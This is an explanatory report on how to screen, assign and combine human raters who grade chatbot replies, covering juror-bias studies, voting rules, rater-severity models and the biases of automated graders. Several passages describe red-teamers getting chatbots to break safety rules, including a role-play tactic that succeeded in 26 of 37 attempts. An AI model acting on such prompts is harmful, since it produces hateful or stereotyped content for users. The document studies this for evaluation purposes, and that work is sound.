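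Rose and Diamond found that a juror's confidence may also sway judges. They wrote six short cases in which a juror had a troubling connection to the trial but claimed they could be fair. Only the juror's last answer varied. Half of the readers of each case saw a firm answer, such as "Yes", and half saw a hesitant one, such as "I would try". Readers then predicted whether the average judge would remove that juror.

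Three of the cases involved harm to the juror or a relative: a rape 40 years earlier, the sexual abuse of a daughter, and a niece killed by a drunk driver. The other three involved a connection to a victim or a victim's family. For each set of three jurors, the table shows how many people expected the judge to remove.

| People asked | Harm to juror or relative: firm answer | Hesitant answer | Connection to a victim: firm answer | Hesitant answer |
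|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77 judges | 2.67 | 2.89 | 2.47 | 2.82 |
| 53 lawyers in the same state | 1.72 | 2.42 | 1.63 | 2.48 |
| 78 public defenders in another state | 1.03 | 1.88 | 1.88 | 1.84 |
| 105 prosecutors in that other state | 1.60 | 1.91 | 1.89 | 2.15 |

The judges' predictions differed reliably with jurors' confidence only for jurors who had a connection to a victim. For jurors who had suffered harm themselves or in their family, the difference could be due to chance. The judges expected nearly all of these jurors to be dismissed whatever they said, so confidence could make little difference. Both the public defenders and the lawyers in the judges' state thought confidence would matter in these cases.

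These are predictions about imaginary jurors, and Rose and Diamond suspect that the judges overestimated how many people courts remove. In an earlier study of 13 felony trials, Rose found that judges never removed a juror for bias if the juror claimed to be able to be fair. One of those jurors had been raped as a child and was being considered for a rape trial. A lawyer removed her without having to give a reason.

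Rose and Diamond also asked 343 people waiting for jury duty whether the judge should remove each juror. Their answers didn't depend on whether the juror sounded firm or hesitant. A judge may find a firm promise useful because rejecting it implies that the court doesn't believe the juror. A manager interviewing raters faces the same awkwardness and may also prefer the applicant who sounds sure. That would favour naturally confident people, and nothing in this research suggests that they grade more fairly.

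### Whether to act on a "no"

The best argument for continuing to ask applicants whether they can grade fairly is that a "no" is probably sincere, since it may lose them work. (A juror's "no" is more suspect, because she may be trying to get out of jury service.) Anyone who wants the work has a reason to say "yes", so on this view an employer should ignore that answer and act only on a "no".

A sincere answer can still be inaccurate. In the malpractice experiment, people who admitted bias did not judge the doctor more harshly than people who denied it. Plaintiff Magazine reports that, among people who had read the damaging article, excluding those who admitted bias raised the share of verdicts against him, so they must have been more lenient than those who claimed to be fair. They may have overcorrected, or the result may have been chance, since the researchers' later summary reports no difference.

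However, the experiment provides weaker evidence about people who answer "no" than about those who answer "yes", because so few answered "no". If the 87% and the sample of about 1,000 come from the same experiment, only about 65 people who had read the damaging article admitted bias or were unsure. The difference between their verdicts and those of the other 435 has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a sizeable difference.

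The researchers also grouped people who said they could not be fair with people who were unsure. A firm "no" might predict biased judgements even if "I'm not sure" does not. The California trials can't show whether it does, because the judges removed everyone who gave a firm "no", so nobody knows how they would have voted.

The data therefore do not show that a "no" is more accurate than a "yes", but an employer still has a good practical reason to act on a "no". If a rater says she can't grade replies about stalking fairly, the employer loses little by giving her other replies to grade at the same pay. Making her continue could upset her, and her grades might be as unfair as she fears. This justifies excusing her from the topic, but not discarding grades she has already given.

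The employer can also invite her to explain, without requiring it. An answer such as "I would fail any reply that tells someone to call the police" is specific enough to compare with the rubric. If she says only that she worries about being unfair, she could choose to grade a few items to see whether the worry is justified.

Robertson and colleagues suggest a much stricter response for courts. They write that because jurors' assurances are so unreliable, judges might disqualify people with an obvious potential for bias, including anyone who has suffered the kind of injury at issue. Their experiment shows that asking people whether they can be fair is a poor way to detect bias, but it tested the effect of a news article, so it does not show that people who have suffered such an injury are biased.

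### How far this applies to raters

None of the rater studies described so far compared raters' grades with what they had said beforehand about whether they could grade fairly. The juror research is therefore the closest evidence, but a rater's situation differs from a juror's in ways that should make a rater's self-assessment easier to improve.

A juror who predicts that she can be impartial usually never learns whether she was right. A rater can see how she did on the trial items before she says whether she can grade the topic fairly, so her answer partly describes what she has already done. She may still be wrong about kinds of reply that the trial items did not include.

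A rubric can also leave raters less room for bias than a verdict leaves jurors. The mock jurors had to award damages for pain and suffering, for which no fixed scale exists. A rater's opinion of her own fairness hardly matters when she applies a factual criterion. It would matter more for a criterion such as "shows compassion", but she would also find it harder to notice that her past was influencing her judgement of it.

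An employer could run the missing study at little cost. It would ask every applicant, before the trial items, whether she expects to grade fairly, keep the answers from anyone involved in hiring, and later compare them with the grades. If each applicant graded 20 items, 65 people who answered "no" or "unsure" would supply 1,300 grades, whereas the mock jurors supplied one verdict each. Grades from the same person tend to resemble one another, so 20 grades would not be 20 times as informative as one verdict, but they would show which kinds of reply each person gets wrong. The employer should analyse "no" and "unsure" separately. If neither group made more errors than the applicants who answered "yes", the employer could stop asking the question.

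## Assigning, checking and combining grades after screening

After choosing its raters, an employer must decide who grades which replies and how to combine several people's grades into one result. These choices can change the result more than excluding people does, and they don't require anyone to lose work.

### What excluding targets does to the results

Suppose 29% of a pool of raters have been targets of online abuse, as in the large 2021 survey. Each target has a 39% chance of flagging a particular borderline reply, and everyone else has a 30% chance. A rater picked at random then has a 32.6% chance of flagging it (0.29 × 39% + 0.71 × 30%). If five raters grade the reply and the majority decides, they flag it 19.9% of the time. If the targets are screened out, the two figures fall to 30% and 16.3%.

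The majority flags less often than a single rater because at least three of the five must flag the reply, which seldom happens when each is more likely to pass it. Among 1,000 equally borderline replies, excluding targets would cut the number flagged from about 199 to 163. The next table repeats the calculation for other replies, using the survey's odds ratio for targets.

| Chance that a non-target flags the reply | Chance that a target does | Majority of five, whole pool | Majority of five, targets excluded |
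|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| 30% | 39% | 19.9% | 16.3% |
| 50% | 60% | 55.4% | 50.0% |
| 80% | 86% | 95.5% | 94.2% |

Exclusion makes little difference when most raters agree anyway. Its effect is largest for replies that divide them.

These figures assume that the employer picks the five raters at random, that they grade independently, and that all targets have the same chance of flagging a reply. They also assume that the difference found in the survey would be just as large for chatbot replies graded with a rubric, which is the most doubtful assumption.

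The calculation does not show which result is right, because the whole pool's 36 extra flags could be real faults or false alarms.

The voting rule affects the result much more than excluding targets does. If two flags out of five were enough, instead of three, the whole pool would flag the borderline reply 52.5% of the time rather than 19.9%, and the pool without targets would flag it 47.2% of the time. An employer worried about the shift of under four points that exclusion causes under the three-flag rule should first check whether it has a good reason for requiring three flags.

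Excluding raters also increases the workload for those who remain. If 71 people do the grading that 100 did before, each of them reads 41% more of the distressing material.

### Skipping topics and items

Recusal keeps people in the pool, but it can produce the same results as exclusion. If half the targets choose to skip replies about stalking, targets' share of the people grading that topic falls from 29% to 17%. The employer may never notice, because its records still show a mixed pool.

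Skipping single items has a smaller effect, though the skipped items tend to be the ones that most resemble real cases. The employer needs spare raters to grade them, and it should count how many items raters skip on each topic. If the raters who know most about stalking keep skipping items about it, pressing them to continue would defeat the purpose of letting them skip, but the employer can look for others with that experience who want to grade those items.

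### Trial items and repeated items

Trial items work best when the right answer is not in dispute. Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, had a contractor test applicants on 50 questions about toxic comments. Applicants had to answer at least 75% correctly and saw an explanation for each question they got wrong. The researchers wanted to compare African American, LGBTQ and other raters, so they left out ambiguous comments about those groups, which would have required deciding in advance whose reading was correct.

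An employer can follow the same principle by using only items on which specialists and people with experience of the harm agree. But such a test shows little about how someone will grade borderline replies, where raters' leanings matter most. Contested items are still useful if the employer asks for reasons and doesn't score the answers.

Repeating an item is an easier check and needs no answer key. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an invented project in which raters label tweets in batches of 40. Each batch contains five checks: one instruction to give a particular answer, two repeated tweets, and two tweets that the team considers clearly inoffensive or clearly offensive. The team discards a batch if the rater fails two or more checks. Repeated tweets catch careless raters without penalising those who consistently hold an unusual view.

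The invented project also rejects applicants who don't label several plainly toxic tweets as toxic. That test catches only lenient raters, since someone who flagged everything would pass. A trial set for grading chatbots therefore needs many replies that are upsetting to read but acceptable under the rubric.

### How STAR settled disagreements

When two raters disagree, a third can decide. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) used this method on 8,360 conversations in which 225 red-teamers tried to make a chatbot break its developer's safety rules. Two raters judged each conversation on a four-step scale from "definitely broken" to "definitely not broken" and explained their ratings. If the ratings were two or more steps apart, a third person read the conversation and both explanations, then gave their own rating and reasons. The team kept all three ratings.

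Under this procedure, two raters could reach opposite conclusions without anyone calling in a third, because "probably broken" and "probably not broken" are only one step apart. An employer that has to decide whether each reply passes or fails should send those cases to a third rater too.

The third raters usually agreed with part of each explanation. The explanations also revealed gaps in the rules, for example over whether a story containing a harmful stereotype counts as promoting it. A third rater can settle a single case, but the same disagreement will recur unless the developer rewrites the rule.

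Careful grading took 1,622 hours, or about 12 minutes per conversation, which was slightly more time than the red-teamers spent on the attacks. An employer that can't afford two ratings for everything could have a second rater grade a random sample to find out which topics raters disagree on. Neither full double rating nor sampling reveals a leaning that both raters share.

### Matching raters to the group under attack

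Weidinger and colleagues also matched raters to the material. Medical professionals graded conversations about medicine, and fact-checkers graded those about public affairs. When a red-teamer tried to elicit hatred or stereotypes about a group defined by race, gender or both, members of that group usually graded the conversation. The team also had people outside the group grade some of these conversations, to see whether matching affected the grades. The table shows how often each set of raters said the chatbot had definitely or probably broken the rule.

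| Rule | Members of the group | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 50% | 41% |
| Discriminatory stereotypes | 44% | 41% |
| Both rules together | 45% | 39% |

The difference for stereotypes could easily be due to chance. The paper's text gives the outsiders' figure for both rules together as 30%. This is probably a misprint, since they flagged about 41% under each rule separately, and even 39% would be slightly too low. The two sets of raters also mostly judged different conversations, because only 17% of the conversations had ratings from both.

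Weidinger and colleagues interpret the higher rate among group members as greater sensitivity, but it could also include more false alarms. The raters' explanations are more informative than the rate. Group members more often objected to indirect references and supposedly flattering stereotypes, while outsiders more often objected when the chatbot did not challenge a user's prejudiced remark. A panel with both would probably notice more than either group alone.

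Later research has not confirmed that matching makes grades more severe. In Suvarna and colleagues' 2025 study, outsiders flagged more posts overall than group members did. This doesn't strictly contradict the STAR results, because Suvarna's raters judged whether a post would be toxic to a group, while STAR's judged whether a chatbot had broken a rule. Both studies matched people by identity, which is a poor guide to what has happened to them. An employer can use matching to bring in knowledge, but can't assume it will make grades more or less severe.

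### Reporting groups of raters separately

An employer can also leave a disagreement between groups unresolved and report each group's results. Goyal and colleagues had three separate pools grade the same 25,500 comments: African American raters, LGBTQ raters, and raters who were neither. Five people from each pool graded each comment.

The average differences were small and not all in the same direction. The African American pool's odds of calling a comment a threat were about 1.4 times the third pool's, but its odds of calling a comment an insult were slightly lower. But on about 12% of comments, a specialised pool's mean toxicity rating differed from the third pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. Of these comments, 71% mentioned one of the identity groups, compared with about half of those on which the pools' means were identical. Chance would produce some gaps of this size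 between any two panels of five, but it would not concentrate them on particular subjects.

An employer could do the same for raters with and without past experience of harm, using answers that raters give voluntarily after the last batch. The main drawback is that this takes many grades. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 39% and 30%, the employer would need about 440 independent grades from each group, and more if each rater supplies several.

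A developer who reports each group's results separately must also say how much weight each group should have, a choice that a single published average hides. In the earlier example, weighting the two groups by their share of the pool gives 32.6%, while weighting them equally gives 34.5%.

### Estimating each rater's severity

Statisticians can estimate how severe each rater is and adjust the results to allow for it. They often use a *Rasch model*, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. For a grade of "flag" or "pass", the simplest version is:

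log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = h + s

Here p is the chance that a rater flags a reply, h is how harmful the reply appears to raters in general, and s is the rater's severity, which is zero for an average rater. The left-hand side is the natural logarithm of the odds. If h is −0.85, an average rater flags the reply 30% of the time. For a rater with a severity of 0.4, h + s is −0.45, so that rater flags it 39% of the time.

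Suppose Ana flags 50 of 100 replies from an old chatbot, and Ben flags 40 of 100 from its replacement. The new chatbot looks safer, but Ana is also the stricter grader. On another 100 replies that both graded, Ana flagged 39 and Ben flagged 30. Their log-odds of flagging a shared reply are −0.45 and −0.85, so Ana's severity is about 0.40 higher than Ben's.

Ana's result for the old chatbot was 50%, which has a logarithm of zero. Subtracting 0.40 gives −0.40, or 40%. Ben would therefore probably have flagged as many replies from the old chatbot as he did from the new one, and the apparent improvement disappears. (This shortcut treats the replies in each set as equally harmful. The full model estimates h for every reply.)

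The adjustment requires a lot of shared grading. With only 100 shared replies, the margin of error around 0.40 could be as large as 0.6 either way, so Ana might not be more severe at all. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) uses 50,070 social media comments labelled by 11,143 people. Seventy of the comments, each with more than 200 ratings, were the basis for the original hatefulness scale.

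*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applies models of this family to human grades of AI systems. For scores with more than two steps, *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses a version with extra terms for the criterion and for the difficulty of moving up each step. In that paper, a higher severity means a stricter rater, whereas in Sachdeva and Boudol's paper it means a rater who is slower to call something hateful. Anyone using such a model should check what a higher severity means, because adjusting in the wrong direction would double the error.

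A more serious problem is that the model cannot distinguish harshness from knowledge. If Ana flags more replies because she recognises dangers that Ben overlooks, adjusting her grades to match his removes real dangers from the results. The employer should read a sample of the replies they grade differently before adjusting any grades.

The simple formula also misses a rater who is strict about only one topic, such as stalking. Adding a term for each combination of rater and topic can detect this, but each rater then has to grade many replies on every topic.

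A different kind of model sorts raters by how they grade, without information about their lives. *Modeling Multi-Rates Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* does this for judgements of racism. It finds clusters of raters with similar views and gives every text a separate score from each cluster. An employer could use this method to find a minority view without asking anyone about past harm. The employer would not know where the view came from, though, and would still have to decide whether it fits the rubric.

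### Giving different criteria to different raters

Judging one reply can require different kinds of knowledge. In the study of technology-based abuse, for example, researchers applied some criteria and survivors applied others. An employer could similarly ask a clinician whether a reply's medical information is correct, and ask people who have been suicidal whether the reply would have made them stop reading.

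Expertise can also cause errors if a criterion doesn't call for it. Díaz and colleagues cite research in which medical experts were more likely than other people to say wrongly that a text stated a link between two medical facts, because they already knew of the link and read it into the text. A stalking survivor might likewise credit a chatbot with a warning it only hinted at. For a criterion such as "the reply tells the user to save the messages", a careful rater with no special knowledge may do better.

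Training does not always replace experience, however. Díaz and colleagues also describe a study of images posted on Twitter by young people involved with gangs in Chicago. Social work graduate students who had been trained for the task interpreted the images very differently from people with ties to the community.

Dividing the criteria among raters means paying several people to read the same conversation and deciding what to do when their answers conflict. If a specialist calls the advice safe but survivors say they could never follow it, averaging the two scores would hide the problem, so the developer should see both. A comment box on every item is easy to add and lets survivors point out dangers the specialist missed.

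### Why red-teamers should not grade their own attempts

Participants in the Korean study judged their own attempts. Kim and colleagues report 82 attempts, with 52 successes, 16 failures and 14 too ambiguous to judge. The success rate is 63% if ambiguous attempts count as failures and 80% if they count as successes.

A person who has spent ten minutes trying to get a chatbot to produce an insult may see one in a vague answer. Past harm can also make the results harder to interpret. Participants who were more sensitive to bias recorded more successes (a correlation of 0.49). They may have been better at provoking the chatbot or counted milder answers as successes. When the same person attacks and grades, it is impossible to tell from the figures which explanation is right.

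Comparisons between tactics have the same problem. Participants judged that asking the chatbot to play a prejudiced character succeeded in 26 of 37 attempts. A company deciding which weakness to fix first would want someone else to confirm those judgements.

STAR shows that a study can separate red-teaming from grading without hiring two workforces. Of its 313 participants, 198 did both tasks, but nobody saw the same conversation twice. Red-teamers recorded whether they thought the chatbot had broken a rule, though the analysis used ratings from other people.

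An employer should keep the red-teamer's explanation, since she may have recognised an allusion that a stranger would miss. The grader can rate the conversation first, then read the explanation and decide whether to change the grade. Recording both grades shows how much the explanation affected the grader's judgement.

Separating the tasks also lets people who have been harmed contribute without having to write abuse about themselves. In STAR, red-teamers who belonged to the group under attack made the chatbot break the assigned rule in 26% of conversations, compared with 29% for outsiders, a difference that could be due to chance. STAR compared people by group identity, not past harm, and its result doesn't rule out a small advantage for either side. Still, it gives an employer little reason to press a survivor to write attacks when she would rather grade.

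### Automated graders and the people behind them

Having a language model do the grading usually doesn't avoid the problem, because the company still chooses the model by checking its grades against people's labels, as the study of simulated teenagers did with clinicians' labels. If the candidate models differ in severity, this check will favour the one whose severity is closest to the raters' own.

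A tool can look better or worse depending on whose labels it is tested against. Suvarna and colleagues tested existing tools for detecting toxic language against labels from members of the groups concerned. On average, the tools matched these labels for 63.6% of posts, and for 59.6% of those with a surrounding conversation. A company that had tested the tools only against outsiders' labels would not have known how often they differed from the views of the people being discussed.

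High agreement can also hide an important difference. Suppose an automated grader marks 1,000 replies, 900 easy and 100 borderline. Human raters without past harm flag 30 of the borderline replies. The grader flags the same 30 plus nine more, and agrees with them on everything else. It matches the human raters on 99.1% of all replies but flags 30% more borderline replies than they do, which is as large as the difference between targets and other raters in the earlier example.

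Sachdeva and Boudol looked for such differences in nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They placed the models on a scale of hatefulness built from human ratings, and found that all nine saw signs of hatefulness more readily than the median human rater. The models' severity also depended on whom a comment was about. They tended to flag comments about Muslims more readily than their overall severity would predict, and comments about gay people less readily. Of the 126 combinations of model and group, 82 showed a statistically significant shift.

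Question order also mattered. When the researchers reversed it, four of the nine models became significantly less likely to choose a more hateful rating. An automated grader can have biases that vary by topic even though it has no personal history to disclose, and an employer can check for them with the same methods it uses for people.

Close agreement with human scores is reassuring only if those scores are sound. *Judging the Judges* reports that a language model scoring school essays was about as severe as the human expert and agreed well with the expert's scores. If the expert had been too harsh on one kind of essay, that agreement would not have revealed it.

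A company should check an automated grader against each group of raters separately, and report the grader's results on borderline replies apart from those on easy ones. If the company excluded people who had experienced harm from the human check, it should say so, because their absence may have affected every later automated grade.

### What to record and publish

*CrowdWorkSheets* is a set of questions that Díaz and colleagues devised for people who collect labels from online workers. The questions cover the wording of the task, the choice of raters, the platform and pay, the analysis of disagreements, and the release of the data. Two of them directly concern screening: whether the project should give priority to certain perspectives, and whether including others would be harmful. In both cases, the project must explain how it found or screened out the people concerned.

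The invented tweet-labelling project recruits people with "direct experience" of online harassment. Its definition covers people who have been harassed, people who have seen content disparaging their group, and moderators of online forums. It therefore mixes targets with witnesses, two groups that leaned in opposite directions in the 2021 survey. A project should publish its definition and, if the groups are large enough, the share of raters who fit each part of it.

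A broad definition does give raters more privacy. If a company announces that all its raters have survived sexual assault, a rater who mentions working on the project reveals that she is a survivor. Her participation reveals much less if the pool also includes counsellors and relatives.

The table lists what an employer could publish about a grading project. The minimum group size of ten is a cautious choice, and no study described here has tested it.

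| Subject | Publish | Keep private |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | The exact questions, when raters answered them, and the rules for excluding people | Individual answers |
| Past experience of harm | A rounded share of the pool, and how many people declined to answer | Results for any group of fewer than ten people |
| Recusal | The share of items that raters skipped on each topic | Who skipped them |
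| Disagreement | The number of raters per item, the voting rule, and how often a third person decided | Explanations that mention a rater's own life |
| Severity adjustments | Results before and after the adjustment | Each person's estimated severity |
| Automated grading | Who produced the labels used to choose or check the grader | The list linking raters' names to their codes |

Weidinger and colleagues told raters they could draw on their feelings and "lived experience" when explaining their ratings. This may produce better explanations, but a rater might also reveal something private, such as that a reply reminded her of her former husband. The employer should paraphrase such comments before showing them to anyone outside the grading team.

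Protecting raters can also take away some of their control. In the invented project, the team publishes every individual label with broad demographic categories and keeps no record of who gave which label. Raters therefore cannot withdraw their labels later, and the project tells them so in advance. An employer that wants to estimate severity has to link each person's grades under a code. Goyal and colleagues left raters' personal information with the contractor and received only grades under pseudonyms. A contractor could let raters withdraw for a fixed period and then destroy the list of names.

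Even totals can expose an individual rater. Suppose 12 raters each grade the same 100 replies, and a company reports that they raised 369 flags in total and that the 11 raters without past experience of harm raised 330. Anyone can subtract to find that the remaining rater raised 39. If colleagues know who she is, they now know both her history and how many flags she raised. The company should publish only the total for all 12 raters, and check that no earlier report gives the total for the 11.
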